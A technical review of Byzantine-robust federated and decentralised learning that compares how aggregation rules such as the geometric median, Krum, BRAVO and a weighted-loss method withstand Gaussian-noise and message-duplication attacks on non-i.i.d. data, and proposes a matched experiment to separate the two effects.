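Some defences make the problem worse by strengthening the preference for typical messages. According to the weighted-loss paper, the server in FoundationFL scores each message by its distance from the largest and smallest values in every coordinate, then adds n/2 copies of the message farthest from these extremes before applying a robust rule. With i.i.d. data, that message probably represents the honest workers well. If each worker holds data for only one digit, no message is representative, and the added copies act like a sample-duplicating attack. With 30 workers, the server would add 15 copies, more than twice as many as the six attackers send.

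BOBA instead uses a small dataset on the server to estimate the gradient for each class, reconstructs each worker's class mixture from its message, and discards messages whose mixture is impossible or abnormal. This can protect honest workers with rare data. But a copy has the same mixture as the real worker's message, so if the original passes the filter, the mixture provides no basis for rejecting the copies.

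### Reweighting the classes on each worker

The weighted-loss method, called WoLA, reduces the differences between honest workers before they send anything. Let pᵢ(c) be the share of class c in worker i's data, and μ(c) the average gradient for that class. If the images of a class are similar on all workers, the worker's gradient is approximately

∇fᵢ ≈ Σ pᵢ(c) μ(c), summing over the classes c

Workers therefore disagree mainly because their class shares differ. Before training, they agree on a target distribution q. Each worker then reweights the errors on its samples so that its gradient looks as if its data followed q. Giving every sample of class c the weight q(c)/pᵢ(c) has this effect:

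Σ pᵢ(c) · (q(c)/pᵢ(c)) · μ(c) = Σ q(c) μ(c)

Weighting the loss gives all honest workers nearly the same expected gradient, so copying one of them causes almost no bias, and robust rules can work as they do on i.i.d. data. The server doesn't need to know B, and the weights require hardly any computation. The weighted-loss paper reports clear gains over earlier methods across several models, datasets, aggregation rules and attacks.

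However, reweighting cannot supply classes that a worker doesn't have. If a worker holds only sevens, reweighting only makes its gradient longer or shorter. WoLA therefore cannot align the workers in the standard example, where every worker holds a single digit, and it would leave the duplication problem there unchanged.

Reweighting also makes gradients noisier when a class is rare but present. Suppose a worker has 2,000 images, of which 91% are sevens and 1% belong to each of the other nine digits. To reach a target of 10% per digit, it must give each seven a weight of 0.11 and every other image a weight of 10. Its full gradient then depends mostly on 180 images, and a typical batch of 32 contains only about three of them. Reweighting therefore reduces variation between workers but increases variation within each worker, which the server can reduce with larger batches or momentum.

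Attackers can also exploit the target distribution. Workers may have to report their class shares to the server, which reveals something about their data and lets Byzantine workers lie. Suppose honest workers hold all ten digits in equal proportions overall, and the server averages the reports of 30 workers. If the six attackers claim to have only sevens, the target share of sevens becomes 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 28%. Plain averaging would give sevens the same share if the attackers copied a worker that held only sevens. The paper acknowledges that attackers can lie about their data and argues that their influence remains limited. The size of the bias in this example is consistent with that, but the attackers need to lie successfully only once, before training begins.

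## Studies that test both attacks

Three studies test the same methods against both Gaussian noise and duplication. The robust methods generally withstand the noise, but several fail under duplication. Two of the studies also change how the data are divided when they change the attack, so the cause of these failures is uncertain.

### The three set-ups

Peng and colleagues train softmax regression on MNIST with 30 workers, six of them Byzantine. They test the geometric median alone, with SAGA, with resampling and with both (their own method), so readers can see what each part contributes. They also test the plain mean, Krum and RSA.

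*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, the paper that introduced BRAVO, uses a network of 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, with no server. Any two workers share a link with probability 0.5, so each has about 50 neighbours. The model is again softmax regression, on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The paper compares both versions of BRAVO with DRSA, plain averaging and two methods called ByRDiE-S and BRIDGE-S, in which a worker takes a trimmed mean of its neighbours' models. It measures the accuracy of one randomly chosen honest worker's model.

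Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, study data that arrive as a stream. In each round, new data test the current model before the model learns from them. The measure of success is regret:

regret after T rounds = Σ fₜ(wₜ) − min over w of Σ fₜ(w)

Here wₜ is the model in round t and fₜ is the honest workers' average error on that round's data. Regret is the total error beyond that of the best fixed model. The average excess error per round shrinks to zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but persists if regret grows in proportion to T.

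Dong and colleagues compare the plain mean with seven robust rules: the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum, centred clipping, Phocas and FABA. FABA repeatedly discards the message farthest from the mean of those that remain, then averages the rest. The rules face three tasks:

- least-squares regression with ten parameters on synthetic data, with 5 of 30 workers Byzantine;
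- softmax regression on MNIST, also with 5 of 30;
- a pre-trained ResNet18 image model on CIFAR10, with 1 of 5.

This is the only one of the three studies that runs both attacks on both i.i.d. and non-i.i.d. data.

### Gaussian noise on i.i.d. data

Plain averaging failed under Gaussian noise in all three studies when the workers had i.i.d. data from MNIST. All the robust methods tested by Peng and colleagues and in the BRAVO paper withstood the noise, as did all seven rules in Dong and colleagues' MNIST test. Both versions of BRAVO also learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the other methods in the BRAVO paper, especially on FashionMNIST. The paper measured much larger gradient noise on FashionMNIST than on MNIST, so variance reduction had more noise to remove.

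The Gaussian noise in Dong and colleagues' MNIST test is very strong for its standard deviation. The noise comes from N(0, 200), so its standard deviation is about 14 if 200 is a variance. The workers send whole models, so the server doesn't multiply the noise by the step size. An honest worker sends w − ηg, where w is the shared model, g its gradient and η the step size. At a step size of 0.01, noise of 14 in a model has the same effect as noise of 1,400 in a gradient. A plain mean also shrinks the entire shared model by a sixth in every round, because the false models have mean zero.

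In a small demonstration in the BRAVO paper, four workers estimate a single number, and one of them sends Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100. DRSA can resist this noise, and it settles closer to the right answer when the honest workers use larger batches, so the remaining error depends partly on their sampling noise.

The least-squares task separates the robust rules more clearly than MNIST does. With a shrinking step size, five of the seven rules had regret that grew more slowly than T under both Gaussian noise and duplication. Dong and colleagues do not include Krum or centred clipping among the five. This is consistent with the paper's theory, which gives no error bound for centred clipping and, at this Byzantine fraction, gives Krum the weakest bound of the six rules it covers. When the honest workers sent momentum-based updates, regret grew more slowly than T under all the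 rules.

### Duplication

Duplication caused no failures of the robust rules in Dong and colleagues' MNIST test on i.i.d. data, in line with Karimireddy and colleagues' results.

The results were very different when each worker held a single digit. In Peng and colleagues' test, the geometric median with SAGA and resampling reached an accuracy of about 0.73, when the highest possible was about 0.8. That corresponds to about 91% accuracy on the eight remaining digits. Softmax regression reaches only about 92% on all ten digits without an attack, so copying can have reduced this method's accuracy on the eight digits very little.

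Resampling without SAGA also worked, but was less accurate, and RSA did well. Krum and the geometric median performed worse. Adding only SAGA to the geometric median did not solve the problem, because most of the variation here is between workers.

The BRAVO paper uses the same Byzantine fraction. Its ceiling is also 0.8, because ten workers shared each digit and the 20 attackers held all the data for two digits. DRSA and both versions of BRAVO came close to the ceiling, while ByRDiE-S and BRIDGE-S failed. The paper attributes their failure to majority voting.

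The proportions support this explanation. A typical worker has about ten Byzantine neighbours, plus about five honest neighbours for each of the eight remaining digits, so about 15 neighbours represent the copied digit. These are the same proportions as in the unit-vector example, where trimming discarded every digit except the copied one. The comparison is only approximate, because workers' models are more alike than their gradients.

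Dong and colleagues found that robust rules did not perform well on MNIST split by digit, with or without momentum. This is probably not because the honest workers had no examples of some digit. Three workers held each digit, and the five Byzantine workers were chosen at random, so the chance that they included all three holders of any digit is about 2.5%. The discussion of this split does not separate the attacks, so it is not clear how much harm each one did.

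The ResNet18 test used a milder split in which each worker had four of the ten classes. Accuracy was lower than on i.i.d. data, but the methods remained somewhat robust. Copying also changes the mix of classes less than in Peng and colleagues' MNIST test. If each worker has equal amounts of its four classes, a copied class that two honest workers hold rises from 12.5% of the honest data to 15% of the effective distribution, compared with 30% in the MNIST test.

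#### A worked example with three workers

One of Dong and colleagues' theoretical examples is in effect a duplication attack, although they do not describe it that way. The model is a single number w, and training starts at w = 1. Two honest workers have errors ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², so the best value is w = 0. A third worker is Byzantine.

The first worker is already at its own optimum and sends 1. The second sends 1 − 2η. If the Byzantine worker copies the first worker, the server receives 1 twice, and both the median and the geometric median return 1. This repeats in every later round, so the model never moves. Its error exceeds the minimum by ½ in each round, so regret grows in proportion to T.

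A plain mean does much better. It gives two thirds of the weight to the copied worker, so the model settles where

(2/3)(w − 1) + (1/3)(w + 1) = 0

which gives w = 1/3. The excess error is then ½ × (1/3)² = 1/18 per round, one ninth of the geometric median's. The mean also has regret that grows in proportion to T, but at a much lower rate.

### Changing the model and the number of attackers

Peng and colleagues also tested duplication on small neural networks with two layers of 50 neurons each. In these runs, they compared only the four versions of the geometric median.

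| Method | MNIST, 3 of 30 workers Byzantine | COVTYPE, 3 of 21 workers Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | Fails | Worst of the four |
| With SAGA | Good accuracy | Clearly below the combination |
| With resampling | Below the combination | Clearly below the combination |
| With both | Better than resampling alone | Best of the four |

SAGA alone was enough for good accuracy on MNIST with three attackers, but not in the softmax test with six. Peng and colleagues attribute the good result to the low Byzantine fraction, and the unit-vector example supports this explanation. With 3 of 30 workers copying, the geometric median puts a weight of about 0.23 on the copied digit, close to the plain mean's 0.20. With 6 of 30, the weight is 0.41 for the geometric median and 0.30 for the mean. So at 10% Byzantine workers, the geometric median is only slightly more biased than the mean, and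 most of the remaining error is sampling noise, which SAGA reduces.

COVTYPE lies between these two cases. In the example, the copied class has a weight of 0.36 under the geometric median and 0.29 under the mean. This agrees with the finding that SAGA alone was no longer enough.

Peng and colleagues also varied the Byzantine fraction under duplication, as did the BRAVO paper. All the methods lost accuracy as the fraction rose, though the methods proposed in each paper kept an advantage. Peng and colleagues regard the decline as confirmation of their theorem, in which the error grows with the Byzantine fraction. But the error in the theorem is the distance from the best model for the honest workers' data, while test accuracy also falls when whole digits are missing from those data. If three, six and nine Byzantine workers hold one, two and three whole digits, the accuracy ceiling falls from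 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7. Even a method that ignored the attackers completely would then lose about 20 points as their number rose from three to nine. The gap between accuracy and the ceiling would be a better test of the theorem than accuracy alone.

### The results side by side

The table covers the main classification tests. A dash means that the paper's discussion gives no separate result.

| Rule or method | Gaussian noise | Duplication | Data split | Byzantine fraction | Source |
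|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Fails | — | Noise: i.i.d.; copying: one digit per worker | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
| Krum | Withstands | Degrades | Same | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
| Geometric median, with or without SAGA | Withstands | Degrades | Same | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
| Geometric median with resampling | Withstands | Works, but less accurate than with SAGA added | Same | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
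| Geometric median with resampling and SAGA | Withstands | About 0.73, ceiling 0.8 | Same | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
| RSA | Withstands | Works well | Same | 6/30 | Peng and colleagues |
| Plain averaging with neighbours | Fails | — | Noise: i.i.d.; copying: one class per worker | 20/100 | BRAVO paper |
| ByRDiE-S and BRIDGE-S | Withstand | Fail | Same | 20/100 | BRAVO paper |
| DRSA and BRAVO | Withstand | Close to the 0.8 ceiling | Same | 20/100 | BRAVO paper |
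| Plain mean | Fails | — | Both attacks: i.i.d. MNIST | 5/30 | Dong and colleagues |
| Seven robust rules | Withstand | Withstand | Both attacks: i.i.d. MNIST | 5/30 | Dong and colleagues |
| Seven robust rules | Poor overall | Poor overall | Both attacks: one digit per worker | 5/30 | Dong and colleagues |
| Seven robust rules | Some robustness | Some robustness | Both attacks: CIFAR10, four classes per worker | 1/5 | Dong and colleagues |

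The dashes matter because the three papers' discussions don't cover how a plain mean performed under duplication on data split by class. Karimireddy and colleagues' copying test is still the best direct evidence that a plain mean can beat robust rules.

### Attack and data split change together

Peng and colleagues and the BRAVO paper both test Gaussian noise only on i.i.d. data and duplication only on non-i.i.d. data. If a rule passes the first test and fails the second, the cause may be the copies, the data split or both. Neither paper reports a run without attackers on the non-i.i.d. split, which would show how much the split alone lowers accuracy. Omitting duplication on i.i.d. data matters little, but omitting Gaussian noise on data split by digit is an important gap.

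The unit-vector example suggests how such a test would turn out if the six attackers sent strong Gaussian noise instead of copies of a message for sevens. The table gives each digit's average weight over many rounds under each attack. The target is 0.125 for all eight digits.

| Rule | Gaussian noise, every digit | Duplication, sevens | Duplication, each other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10, plus very large noise | 0.30 | 0.10 |
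| Geometric median | about 0.125 | 0.41 | 0.084 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.026 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0.125, one digit at a time | 1 | 0 |

The trimmed mean has a low weight under Gaussian noise because it cuts the six highest values in every coordinate. Any of a digit's three ones are kept only if at least four of the six noisy values lie above them. On average this leaves about a fifth of the correct weight, but the digits remain balanced. Krum keeps them balanced only if it breaks ties at random. With real gradients, it might keep choosing the digit whose images are most alike, even without copies.

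According to this calculation, copying itself causes most of the damage to the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median fails under either attack, so the data split alone is enough to explain its failure. For the trimmed mean, the split slows learning and copying biases it towards one digit. The published experiments can't confirm these differences. Varma and colleagues tested Gaussian noise with workers that each held one digit, but Krum and the median performed badly in that setup even without an attack.

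### Settings chosen for each attack

Peng and colleagues tuned all the competing methods by hand for the best results, which makes their own method's advantage more convincing. They used the same step size of 0.5 for their method under both attacks. But a real server doesn't know which attack it faces, so it can't retune each method to suit.

The problem is more serious in the BRAVO paper, where the penalty λ is 0.005 under Gaussian noise, 0.0001 under sign-flipping and 0.02 under duplication. Non-i.i.d. data require a larger λ, which may explain the value for duplication. But the Gaussian and sign-flipping tests both use i.i.d. data and 20 attackers, and their λ values still differ by a factor of 50. The results therefore show how well BRAVO can perform when λ is chosen for the attack. The tests that vary the Byzantine fraction under duplication use λ = 0.005 instead of 0.02, so their results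 are not directly comparable with those of the main duplication test.

Dong and colleagues use the same step-size schedules for both attacks and both data splits on MNIST. This makes the comparison fairer, but the schedules may suit i.i.d. data better than data split by digit. They ran the MNIST experiments only once, so chance could also explain small differences between rules.

Most of the results appear only as curves, and the 0.73 is the only accuracy under duplication stated in the text of any of the three papers. The models are also small, except for ResNet18, which was tested with only one attacker. These limits make the ranking of the successful methods uncertain, but they matter less for large differences, such as the collapse of plain averaging under Gaussian noise.

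Whatever their cause, the failures on non-i.i.d. data also mean that a server whose workers each hold data for only one digit can't rely on Krum or a trimmed mean just because the rule withstood Gaussian noise on i.i.d. data. It remains uncertain how much accuracy the server would recover if the copying stopped.

### Newer studies and a matched experiment

More recent tests do not always cover both attacks. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* tests five attacks, including duplication but not Gaussian noise. Its main results are averages over those five attacks and four aggregation rules. On the most uneven MNIST split with six attackers, average accuracy is 67.5% with nearest-neighbour mixing and 88.9% with WoLA. These averages don't show how much of the improvement occurs under duplication.

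Benchmark suites could make it easier to compare attacks on the same model and data. *SoK* (2025) presents a suite with more than 32 poisoning attacks and defences, three federated learning algorithms and several levels of data heterogeneity. It notes that researchers often evaluate defences against false messages separately from defences against false data.

A matched experiment on the two attacks would keep the following fixed:

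- the model, the starting parameters and the honest workers' random batches;
- the number of workers and the identity of the Byzantine ones;
- the honest workers' data, including every class, so that no class disappears;
- the kind of message, since noise in a model is much stronger than the same noise in a gradient;
- each method's settings, which the researchers would choose before they know the attack.

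The same Byzantine workers would then send Gaussian noise in one run, copies in another and nothing in a third. In the third run, the server would combine only the honest messages, which would show how much the data split alone hurts performance. Repeating all three on i.i.d. data would separate the effect of the attack from that of the split. Testing the plain mean and seven robust rules with five repetitions would take 8 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 240 runs, which is manageable for softmax regression.

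The researchers should also report accuracy for each class, because two models with the same overall accuracy could make very different errors. Without those results, readers can't tell whether a defence protected the rare classes.
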